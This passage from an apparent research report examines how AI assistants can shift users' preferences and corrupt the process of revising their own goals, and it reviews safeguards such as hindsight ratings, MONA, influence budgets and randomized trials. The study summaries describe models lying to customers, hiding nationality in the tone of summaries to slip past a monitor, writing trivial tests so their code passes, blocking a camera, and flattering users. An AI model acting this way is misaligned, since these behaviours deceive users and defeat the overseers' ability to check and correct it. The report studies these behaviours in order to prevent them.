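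The natural shifts objective scores each step by the preferences the person would probably have had at that moment without the system. Suppose Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist but, without the system, would return to his natural state after one step. The best policy under this objective is therefore to show him conspiracy theories at the first step and then stop.

Scoring an assistant by the preferences a person would have developed without AI avoids the lock-in caused by using their initial preferences, but it makes that development the standard for everything. If Ruth would never have changed her mind on her own, the assistant would always be scored by her old views, however good her reasons for abandoning them. The objective can also still reward influence. Without the system, Derek would keep wanting to be a poet, so the best policy under this objective is still to push him into a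 life he will dislike.

The constrained objective allows only policies under which the person's preferences develop exactly as they would have without the system, and selects the one that best satisfies the person's current preferences. This rules out influence on preferences by definition, but it also rules out much of what makes an assistant useful. If an honest answer about pig farms would make Ruth even slightly more likely to change her mind, the assistant can't give it. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, doing nothing is the only optimal policy under this objective.

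The myopic objective considers only the next step, so the system gains nothing from changing preferences in ways that would raise its score later. Influence can still raise the score immediately, as the clickbait example showed. It can also build up as a side effect. An assistant that tries only to please Ruth with its next reply has no reason to convert her, but it may agree with each new doubt she expresses, and eight months of agreement could convert her anyway.

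The privileged objective scores everything by one set of preferences, which the developer considers correct. These might be the preferences that Ruth would have if she were free of cognitive biases. Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with this if the chosen preferences lead to good behaviour, but choosing them is the problem the developer was trying to solve. Satisfying the privileged preferences may also mean changing the person so that she no longer has them, as happens to Derek if the developer privileges his wish to be a poet.

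Carroll and colleagues propose the last objective, ParetoUD, as a way to avoid choosing between versions of a person. UD stands for "unambiguous desirability". A policy is unambiguously desirable if every version of the person gives it at least as high an expected total score as doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every cognitive state θ.

Here π is the policy, π_noop is the policy of doing nothing, and EU_θ is the expected total score according to the person in state θ. ParetoUD accepts a policy that meets this condition unless another policy that meets it is better for one version of the person and at least as good for all the others.

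The following table applies this to Ruth with invented scores. The last column covers the case where a different assistant has persuaded her to support intensive farming.

| What the assistant does | Ruth before | Ruth after | Ruth persuaded the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds any recipe she asks for | 5 | −2 | 5 |
| Finds only meat-free recipes | 1 | 6 | −3 |
| Answers her questions about farms | 2 | 5 | −1 |

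If only Ruth's preferences before and after her change of mind count, ParetoUD allows the assistant to find meat-free recipes or answer questions about farms, but gives no reason to choose between them. It forbids finding whatever recipe she asks for, because after her change of mind she would rather the assistant did nothing.

But Carroll and colleagues include every cognitive state that some policy could bring about. The Ruth who supports intensive farming therefore has a veto, even if she never comes to exist. She objects to both of the remaining options, so the assistant can only do nothing. Doing nothing always meets the condition because no version of Ruth can score it lower than itself. Each additional version of Ruth can only rule out policies, so ParetoUD is likely to permit less when there are more ways to influence someone.

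Two versions of Bob are enough. Natural Bob scores each exposure to conspiracy theories 110 points lower than doing nothing, so he vetoes any policy that would expose him. Because Diana's scores are the same as Bob's, ParetoUD also forbids the trainer from nudging her to exercise.

Kanwal and Tran think that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in real situations. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and suggest that if no action is unambiguously good, developers should consider whether to build the system at all. This advice is reasonable for a new product but less useful once millions of people rely on the system, because withdrawing it would also change their lives. However, Carroll and colleagues show that every other objective they examine can lead to a policy that at least one version of the person considers worse than having no system.

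### What people would want on reflection

Carroll and colleagues classify coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, as a privileged objective. In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without helping him. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for what Fred would want if he knew the facts. The full proposal extrapolates much further, to what a wiser humanity that "had grown up farther together" would want.

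Extrapolation, unlike Ammann's criterion, depends on where Ruth's views would end up rather than on how she reached them. Her new view wouldn't be part of her volition if she would abandon it after learning that the assistant had misdescribed pig farms. It would count if further knowledge and thought would only strengthen it, even if the assistant had first suggested it for bad reasons.

Yudkowsky measures an extrapolation's distance by how hard it would be to explain the result to the person now. She would readily agree with a short-distance result but find a long-distance one incomprehensible. He suggests that long-distance results should have more power to prevent things than to bring them about. He also thinks that people helping a friend should extrapolate only as far as the friend would readily agree, because people extrapolate unreliably and are too inclined to interfere with others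 "for their own good".

In Yudkowsky's proposal, an AI extrapolates people's volition using detailed knowledge of their minds. Its programmers choose the definition of volition that it starts from. Yudkowsky wants the AI to use this definition to work out which definition people would prefer, and then adopt that one. He admits that different starting definitions might lead to different final ones, each the best by its own standard, and that the programmers' choices could make a huge difference to the future.

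In a revision process, this arrangement would put an AI system in charge of determining what people really want from AI systems. People would struggle to detect a slight bias in the system, because the further its result is from what they currently believe, the less able they are to check it. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would approve or reject the predicted outcome, but he worries about letting people from the past veto the future. He expects that interracial marriage would have disgusted even most American abolitionists in 1800, so a judge from that time might have rejected the year 2000 because of its moral progress.

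Franklin and colleagues raise a problem that would remain even if the AI extrapolated perfectly. Many theories define a person's real interests as what she would prefer after rational reflection, with full information and without pressure. These requirements are themselves meta-preferences, and not everyone shares them. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge when they are emotional. If Ruth turned against farming because a slaughterhouse video horrified her, someone has to decide whether calm reflection would correct her reaction or suppress the most important part of it. Yudkowsky's answer is to extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would want them extrapolated, but the AI needs a starting definition to work out what that way is.

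### When values stop working reliably

The computer engineer Wei Dai argues that AI systems could damage people's values even while sincerely trying to help. He compares human values to a machine-learning model, which tends to be reliable on inputs similar to its training data but can fail badly on others. It is also possible to search for inputs that make a model fail, called adversarial examples. Dai sees no reason to think that human values lack these weaknesses, and suspects that people behave sensibly in only a small fraction of the situations they could face.

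A well-meaning AI could take people outside that range in several ways. It might give them new powers faster than their moral thinking could adapt, or create products that parts of their minds can't resist. When it tries to find out what people like most, it may in effect be searching for adversarial examples. It might also answer a sincere request for moral arguments with ones that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

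Suppose Ruth asks the assistant what follows from her new concern for animals. It gives her a careful argument that wild animals suffer more than farmed ones, and that people should therefore clear the forests. She can't find a mistake in it. She asked for the argument, she could have stopped at any time, and she wants to be someone who follows arguments wherever they lead. If she accepts it, her change of mind could pass Ammann's test and satisfy her meta-preferences, but she still wouldn't know whether she had made a moral discovery or been misled by an argument too complicated for her to judge.

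One objection is that people have explicit reasoning as well as intuitions, and often notice when the two disagree. Ruth might distrust the argument because its conclusion seems monstrous. Dai accepts that this gives people some protection, but says that reasoning and intuition can be wrong in the same direction, or that a person can be confident enough in one to override the other. He suggests cults and Nazism as possible examples of people exploiting such failures in others.

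Dai also expects deliberate manipulation to be easier to automate than protection against it. A system trying to manipulate someone can check whether they have accepted a value, so it can learn which methods work. A system protecting them would have to distinguish manipulation from useful discussion, and it is unclear how to specify the difference. Cutting the person off from all discussion would prevent manipulation but also stop their moral development.

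Dai's comparison has a weak point. If an image classifier labels a cat as a dog, we can show the error by looking at the cat. It is less clear how we could show that a person's values are wrong. That requires a standard, such as what the person would endorse after careful thought. But an AI system may influence which standard they accept, or what they conclude when they think carefully.

### The regress

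An assistant that can change people's views on farming can also change their views on which kinds of influence are legitimate. Ashton and Franklin recognise this problem with their own proposal. A recommender that has to respect its users' meta-preferences could first change those meta-preferences, then change the ordinary preferences with the users' approval. They don't know how easy this would be.

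Suppose the panel that revises an assistant's goals has a rule that a user's changed view counts only if the user first raised the subject. Over the next three years, people get used to an assistant that volunteers advice, and the panel drops the rule because it now seems fussy. The developer then counts changes of view it would have ignored before, even though everyone has followed the rules. A higher rule about how to change the rules might have prevented this, but people would have to judge that rule too, and the assistant could influence their judgement. The same would be true of the highest rule, however many levels the developer added.

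The regress means that no standard is completely beyond influence, but the influence may weaken at each level. Ashton and Franklin report that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. If the assistant shifts 15 votes on an amendment but only three on the rule about which views count, the developer might need to add only one or two levels. But a single change to a rule can affect many later amendments. The persuasion experiments provide little evidence about how easily AI systems can change people's standards for legitimate influence.

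Parents and teachers also shape the standards by which children later judge them. But different parents and teachers hold different views, whereas a single assistant can push millions of users toward the same ones.

### What has to stay fixed

One response to the regress is to stop judging individual changes of mind and make sure everyone has a fair say. Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling (2025) argue that AI systems should follow principles that result from a fair process. LaCroix similarly thinks institutions must manage alignment continually, and that affected communities should be able to contest decisions about it. On this approach, Ruth's vote counts as it stands, and so does the vote of a pig farmer who has never used the assistant. If he thinks the assistant has misled people, he can try to convince them before they vote.

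This is roughly how democracies treat sermons and advertising. But Großmann objects that someone has to define what makes the process fair. That means deciding in advance who takes part, how much each vote counts, what information people can get and how they can reopen a decision. Pigs have more at stake than anyone in a decision about farming but can't take part, so the developer must decide whether anyone should represent them. Yudkowsky would begin with all living humans and let them decide later whether to include chimpanzees, which still leaves the first decision to humans. Even a process that treats people fairly and follows all its rules doesn't guarantee that they formed their views independently, because one AI system may have persuaded most of the voters.

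Another response relies on reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's term for the state a person reaches when she has revised her general principles and her judgements about particular cases in light of each other until they fit. Ruth might start with the principle that causing unnecessary suffering is wrong and the judgement that eating bacon is fine, and then have to revise one of them. A single person's equilibrium can't answer the regress, because a fanatic's beliefs may fit together perfectly. A developer could instead start with people who disagree, such as Ruth, the pig farmer and a lifelong vegan, and trust only the conclusions they all reach.

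Agreement between groups is good evidence that a value is right only if nothing else has drawn the groups together. Suppose that in three groups, 20%, 50% and 80% of people initially oppose animal farming. All three consult the same assistant, which moves them halfway towards 70% in each round of reflection. After five rounds, opposition is about 68%, 69% and 70%. A developer could mistake this for a moral truth that people reach from any starting point. Using a different model for each group might not solve the problem, since the six models that Hewitt and colleagues tested had very similar effects on opinion. The developer therefore has to decide which starting points to include, what counts as reflection and which sources remain independent, and even then the groups might never agree.

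A third response is to protect a small set of standards from ordinary revision. Kanwal and Tran propose five constraints on how an AI system may change someone, which they describe as one possible set and "not uniquely correct":

- It should not cause too much conflict between her immediate wants, goals, identity and values.
- She should not reject what happened when she looks back on it.
- It should change her preferences only by a limited amount and at a limited speed.
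- It should not increase the factual errors behind her preferences.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her future options open.

Some of these criteria would resist the regress better than others. An assistant could pass the test of looking back by converting Ruth so thoroughly that she approved of everything it had done. It could also reduce the conflict among her preferences by making her a fanatic. Limits on the amount and speed of change are harder to satisfy this way, but they restrict good influence as well as bad.

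The constraint on factual error is more promising because someone can apply it without deciding whether farming is wrong. The developer could check whether Ruth's beliefs about pig farms are more accurate than they were eight months ago. It would have to test what she believes about typical farms, because the assistant could have misled her with true statements about the worst ones. It would also have to choose a standard of evidence and decide who applies it. Kanwal and Tran restrict the constraint to factual questions and advise caution where evidence is limited. The constraint might not help with the argument for clearing the forests, which could be wrong even if all its facts were right.

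Protecting a standard also protects any mistake in it, which is the original objection to fixed targets. A developer can limit this risk by protecting mainly what people need to notice and correct other mistakes, such as accurate information, the ability to object and the option of changing course. Views about animals and most other moral questions could then still change. The developer takes a side by choosing even this small set, because someone who values tradition or obedience above free inquiry may reject it. The wording also needs an interpreter, which may again be the model that grades the training data.

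## What safeguards can a revision process use, and what do they cost?

A developer can interrupt the feedback loop between an AI system and its alignment target at four points: where people's reactions train the system, where the system changes people's views, where those views enter the revision, and where the result becomes the new target. Experiments support some of the training methods, but those experiments involved shopping advice, loan decisions and a simple game rather than people's values. The evidence for the other safeguards is mostly indirect. Every safeguard has a drawback, which may be expense, lost performance or slower correction of real mistakes.

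### Rating advice after seeing its consequences

A thumbs-up given right after a conversation is partly a prediction. Someone who thanks the assistant for telling her to take a job doesn't yet know what the job is like, and she may be optimistic only because of how the assistant described it. Training on these ratings rewards the assistant for raising expectations as well as for giving good advice.

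Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to remove the reward for raising expectations by showing raters what happened next. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so they simulated them. Once the user has acted on the advice, a language model predicts the outcome, and the rater sees this prediction before giving a score. The two kinds of rating rest on different beliefs:

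- An immediate rating reflects how well the user expects things to go, given what the chatbot has told her.
- A hindsight rating reflects how well things go according to a simulator that hasn't read the conversation.

The simulator may be wrong, but the chatbot can't make it more wrong by exaggerating.

In the main experiment, a shopping chatbot can see the features of three products and the customer can't. The customer scores −1 for buying a product that lacks a feature they need, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, depending on how its price compares with that of the cheapest suitable one. The researchers trained small Llama models on the judgements of simulated customers. With immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose during training while their scores fell below zero. In one case, a customer needed 8K resolution, which none of the products had. The chatbot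 trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did, while the one trained on hindsight ratings said that none did.

The researchers then tried the chatbots on 200 people, half of them for each training method.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
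| Customer's actual score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choice to keep or return the item | 64% | 23% |

Before they learned the outcome, people liked the two chatbots about equally, so a developer relying on ordinary ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better one. Hindsight training also helped slightly outside shopping. On a standard test of sycophancy, where lower scores are better, the original model scored 68.5%, the version trained on immediate ratings 70.0%, and the version trained on hindsight 66.7%.

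The researchers told participants which feature they needed, so the participants couldn't change their minds about what they wanted. The study therefore shows that hindsight can expose a false promise, but not that it can expose a change in values. Hindsight may miss such a change, because Alice, who ended up eating badly and feeling fine about it, would still rate her assistant highly. If a developer waits for real consequences, the assistant has months to influence the person giving the rating, which is the problem Carroll and colleagues found with scoring by final preferences.

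The method also needs a good simulator. Liang and colleagues say that complex situations with many stages would need something more adaptive than their simulation. Predicting how someone will feel after ending a relationship is harder than predicting whether a television has 8K resolution. If the simulator tends to predict that people who follow confident advice end up happy, training will favour confident advice.

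### Approving one step at a time

A developer can also stop rewarding a system for anything that happens after its current step. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method of this kind. (Farquhar also worked on path-specific objectives, which withhold credit for changing people's tastes.) The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to choose the action with the highest value of

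reward now + expected rewards later

whereas MONA replaces the second term:

reward now + approval now.

The approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be in the long run, made without seeing the action's results. The system can still learn to do things that help later, but only if the overseer can see why they would.

In Bob's case, MONA would remove the incentive to turn him into a conspiracy theorist, because the first exposure to conspiracy theories scores −100, doing nothing scores 10, and later gains no longer count. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, showing him more conspiracy theories earns 100 immediately, while doing nothing scores −100. The system would then stop only if the overseer's approval for stopping exceeded its approval for continuing by more than 200 points.

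Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. The setting most like a revision process was a coding task in which a language model wrote the tests later used to evaluate its own code. With ordinary training, the model learned to write one trivial test ten times and then write code that did little except pass it. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on the researchers' hidden tests.

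In the second setting, a model summarises a loan application, then accepts or rejects it using only the summary. A monitor penalises any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. With ordinary training, the model beat that limit without mentioning nationality. It described English applicants more negatively than identical Welsh ones, then used the tone of the summary to decide. With MONA, it scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application made little difference. An assistant that summarises public comments for a panel could also slant them through tone, and a monitor that looked for open advocacy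 would miss it.

The third setting is a small grid game in which a system should push one box into a hole but can earn extra points by blocking a camera and pushing in two boxes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) checked the results that the MONA researchers had released for this game. The ordinarily trained system blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases. The system trained with MONA never blocked it and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

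The approval in that test was calculated using a known correct way to play. A developer would more likely train a model to imitate human overseers, so Heath also tried approval from simple learned classifiers. In the best run, the system never cheated but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence of safety, because a system that fails at nearly everything has few chances to cheat. The runs were also short, with at most 3,072 training steps compared with about a million in the original, and most settings were run only once.

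MONA doesn't stop a system from gaming a single step. A flattering reply can win immediate approval, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the system still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of its current action. The method also doesn't prevent influence that builds up as a side effect, or address what changes between training rounds in a revision process. If the developer retrains the approval model every year on what users have come to like, approval will follow their changed tastes even though each round of training was short-sighted.

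MONA limits performance because a system trained with it won't learn a good strategy that its overseers can't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Writing in January 2025, they did not recommend the method for the systems of the time.

### Why the two training methods conflict

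MONA's approval must not depend on outcomes, which rules out hindsight ratings. Farquhar and colleagues criticise hindsight feedback for depending on outcomes. In an experiment that shows the danger, they based approval of each loan summary on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The model in training again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the tone influenced the copy's decision. An assistant whose reward depended on how a panel later voted, or on how satisfied its members were a year later, could likewise gain by influencing them.

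Each method suits some kinds of question better than others. Hindsight works well when a fact settles whether the advice was good, as with the television, but badly when the advice has changed the person who later judges it. A developer could perhaps get some of both benefits by using late ratings to audit the system but not as reward. The audit would show whether people regretted following the advice, and training would not directly reward the system for making them approve. This combination seems untested, and selecting new versions by their audit results would bring back some of the incentive to win approval.

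### Setting a budget for influence

Changing the feedback leaves influence that arises as a side effect. Kanwal and Tran would limit the amount of influence directly, whatever causes it. They compare a system's policy π with a baseline policy π₀, and measure the gap between the average preferences that each would produce at time t:

Δ(t) = d(average θ under π, average θ under π₀)

Here θ is a person's preference state and d is some measure of distance. The system must then satisfy two limits:

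- The sum of Δ(t) over the whole period must not exceed a budget B.
- Δ(t) must not exceed δ_max at any step.

Suppose a developer measures preferences once a year by the percentage who support a principle, and limits each year's gap (δ_max) to 5 and the total of the gaps (B) to 20. A system that adds one point a year has gaps of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which total 15 after five years. In the sixth year the gap reaches 6 and the total 21, so the system breaks both limits. The hypothetical assistant, which shifted 15 votes out of 100, would break the yearly limit of 5 in its first year.

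The budget adds up gaps rather than changes, so a shift counts again every year it lasts. A sudden shift of 5 points uses up the budget in four years if it persists, but only a quarter of it if it disappears after one. This seems a sensible way to treat lasting influence more strictly. The other limit works less well. Kanwal and Tran intend it to control the speed of change, but as written, it caps the size of the gap at each moment, so a system could create the full 5-point gap overnight. To control speed, a developer would have to limit how much the gap can grow from one step to the next.

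Averages can also hide influence. If an assistant moves half its users up by 10 points and the other half down by 10, the average stays the same and the assistant uses none of its budget. A chatbot that reinforces whatever each user already believes could have this effect. Measuring each person's distance from the baseline would reveal it, but nobody can observe what a particular person would have thought without the system.

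The choice of baseline may decide whether a system passes. Suppose support for an amendment is 60% with the assistant, 45% with no assistant and 56% with a human adviser. The gap is 15 points compared with no assistant, but only 4 compared with the human adviser. Kanwal and Tran allow for both kinds of baseline, suggesting minimal intervention in some contexts and a human tutor in education. A developer who wants to launch a product has a motive to choose the baseline that allows it. The most tempting choice may be last year's version of the same system, which would let support drift by one point a year indefinitely, because each comparison would show a gap of only one point.

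Kanwal and Tran offer this budget as a sketch. They have not tested it experimentally, and they do not specify how to measure preferences or how large the limits should be. The budget also counts good influence, so a tutor could use it up. For now, it is more useful for deciding when to investigate a system than for automatically blocking one.

### Comparing people with and without access

An influence budget requires an estimate of what people would think without the system. The most direct way to get this estimate is to give access to a randomly chosen group and make another group wait. Choosing at random makes the groups comparable.

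Suppose a developer surveys 500 people from each group after a year, and 60% of those with access support an amendment compared with 52% of those without. The difference is 8 points. Its 95% interval is

difference ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n is the size of each group. That gives 8 ± 6.1, or about 2 to 14 points. The developer can be fairly confident that the assistant raised support, but not whether it did so slightly or a lot.

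Small shifts need much larger groups. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of people in each group must then be about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a shift from 50% to 51%, this is 7.84 × 0.4999 / 0.0001, or about 39,000 people per group. With groups of 500, a comparison can reliably detect only shifts of about 9 points or more. This gap is serious because a shift of one point per cycle was enough to turn a minority into a majority in the drift model.

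Recording people's views before they get access makes the comparison more precise. Most people who supported the principle a year ago still do, so earlier answers account for much of the variation within each group. If about half support the principle and a tenth of people switch at random between surveys, the correlation between their two answers is 0.8. A standard adjustment for the earlier answers then reduces the number of people needed to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 of the original, or about 14,000 per group.

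Such records cover only questions the developer thought to ask in advance. Asking can also affect how firmly people hold their views. According to research that Kanwal and Tran review, people often value an option more after choosing it, especially if their preference was weak to begin with. People who commit to a view in a survey might therefore resist the assistant's influence more than ordinary users do, which would lead the developer to underestimate that influence.

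Contact between the groups makes the measured effect smaller than the real one. If the assistant raises support by 10 points among its users, and conversations with them raise support among everyone else by 2 points, the survey shows a difference of 8. If contact always passes on a fifth of the effect, a one-point effect is measured as 0.8 points, and the developer needs about 61,000 people per group to detect it instead of 39,000. Giving or withholding access town by town would reduce contact, but people in the same town tend to resemble each other, so the study would usually need more people in total.

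People without access to one assistant can use a competitor's. If they do, comparing them with people who have access measures how this assistant's effect on opinion differs from its rivals', not how much AI systems have changed opinion overall. The comparison might show almost no difference even if all the assistants had shifted opinion substantially in the same direction.

The people who have to wait also lose a year of a service that might have helped them, and some will drop out. In the second charity study by Parisi and colleagues, 796 people signed up but only 675 were in groups that finished, although the task took less than an hour. A year-long study would probably lose a larger share, and if the people who most want an assistant are the ones who leave, the groups will no longer be comparable.

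### Changing what the panel hears

A developer can keep AI out of the panel's discussion entirely. People would draft the question, write the briefing, and moderate and summarise the discussion, and members would agree not to consult a chatbot until they had voted. Kalla's results suggest that this prevents the strongest kind of influence, a conversation about the amendment itself.

The charity experiment supports this precaution, because AI facilitators changed where the money went. It also suggests that members may object, since the participants who cared most about the result were the least likely to prefer going without a facilitator. But many who did prefer this said their group already agreed, so a facilitator had little to add.

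Keeping AI out has other drawbacks. Professional moderators are expensive, and human organisers have biases too. Members may miss facts that a model would have given them. The ban also can't undo any influence the assistant had on members' opinions during a year of using it beforehand, and it is hard to enforce once they go home.

A developer could test whether AI changes the decision by running some panels with AI and some without, but with only five panels it could detect only a very large effect. Using a formula of the same kind as the one above, Parisi and colleagues calculated that they needed 264 groups of three for an 80% chance of detecting a small effect on agreement (0.19 standard deviations), even though every group tried every condition.

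A less demanding option is to let members consult several AI systems from different companies. This helps to the extent that the systems make different mistakes. Suppose every system pushes opinion 4 points towards volunteering advice, and each also has its own lean, typically about 3 points in a random direction. If members consult three systems, the separate leans typically average out to about 1.7 points, but the shared 4-point push remains.

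Hewitt and colleagues' results suggest that the shared part may be large. A developer could instead assign one system to argue for the amendment and another to argue against it, so that panel members at least hear both cases. The two systems might still leave out the same objections. Using several systems as a safeguard when revising an AI system's goals seems to be untested, and no one seems to have directly compared panels with and without AI.

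### Slowing down and keeping a way back

The remaining safeguards act after the vote. The simplest is to delay adoption and hold a second vote. In the earlier estimate, one openly persuasive conversation raised the amendment's support from 45 votes to 57. If the effect faded as fast as it did in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, support would fall to 49 or 50 votes after a month. This estimate is rough because it combines different experiments. A delay also works only if the influence stops, and members who keep using the assistant between the votes may renew the effect.

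Waiting is harmful when the amendment corrects a real fault. If the assistant's dieting advice harms ten users a day, a six-month delay would let it harm about 1,800 more people. One solution is to adopt restrictions immediately and delay only amendments that give the assistant more freedom or influence. This is a reasonable default, but restrictions can also cause harm. For example, a ban on medical advice might stop the assistant from telling someone to call an ambulance.

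Expiry dates let a developer act quickly without making a mistake permanent. An emergency rule might lapse after 90 days and an ordinary amendment after two years unless the panel renews it. Supporters of the amendment then have to defend it again, whereas without an expiry date its opponents would have to organise a repeal. But after two years, the people voting on renewal may have got used to the change. Useful protections also expire, and each renewal gives the assistant another chance to influence the vote.

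A developer can make changes easier to reverse by keeping the old text and the old model, and by trying an amendment on a small share of users first. Reversing a model can be quick, as it was with OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o, but this may not undo the model's effects on people. For example, users who have lost the habit of asking friends for advice may not regain it when the developer restores the old model.

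A public record of dissent preserves arguments that might otherwise disappear. Suppose 40 members vote against the amendment because they fear people will stop thinking decisions through. If the developer publishes their reasons, a later panel can check whether this happened, even if hardly anyone still worries about it. The members should write the record themselves, because an AI summary might drop the rarest objections. Publishing the reasons takes little effort, but some people may keep quiet to avoid criticism, so the developer should let them remain anonymous. If everyone has heard the same arguments from the same assistant, some objections may never occur to anyone, and the record can't preserve those.

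Delay is the only timing measure with much experimental support, and the support comes from studies of how persuasion fades rather than from trials of revision processes.

### A combination for the panel of 100

The developer in the original example could combine several of these safeguards to decide on the amendment about unrequested advice:

1. Before the year begins, the developer records the views of 1,000 people who have not used the assistant. It gives 500 of them access and asks the others to wait.
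2. At the end of the year, it asks both groups about the amendment in words that people have drafted. If the results match the original example, 60% of those with access and 45% of those without are in favour. The difference is 15 points, with a 95% interval of about 9 to 21.
3. The panel sees this result and discusses the amendment without AI. It hears from users who found the assistant's recommendations helpful and from others who regretted following them.
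4. If the panel votes in favour but most of the people without access are opposed, the amendment goes to a one-year trial. The developer offers the new version to a random selection of willing users, keeps the old version for everyone else, and publishes the dissenters' reasons.
5. During the trial, it asks participants to rate unrequested advice immediately and again six months later, and it compares their decisions with what they had said they wanted beforehand. It doesn't train the assistant on the later ratings.
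6. The panel votes again after the trial. If the amendment passes, it expires after two years unless the panel renews it.

If the comparison group opposes an amendment, the amendment needs more evidence before it becomes permanent, but the group can't veto it. Its members haven't experienced the assistant, so their opposition might reflect independence from it or ignorance of it. The trial also lets people whose votes the assistant changed try to show that its advice was helpful by the standards they held before receiving it.

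In this example, the process would ensure that the assistant's influence alone could not pass the amendment. It would also delay the amendment by at least a year, leave 500 people without the assistant for a year, and add the cost of the surveys and the trial. The developer would need a separate route for urgent faults. If users discovered that the dieting advice was dangerous, the developer could restrict it the same day under a rule that lapsed after 90 days, and ask the panel to confirm or reject the restriction before then.

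The process would still miss slow drift. With groups of 500, it would almost never detect an assistant that added one point of support a year. The developer could enlarge the groups to about 14,000 people and rely on their recorded views, or ask some people to wait several years so a larger difference could build up. Waiting longer would burden those people more and give the rest of the population more time to influence them.
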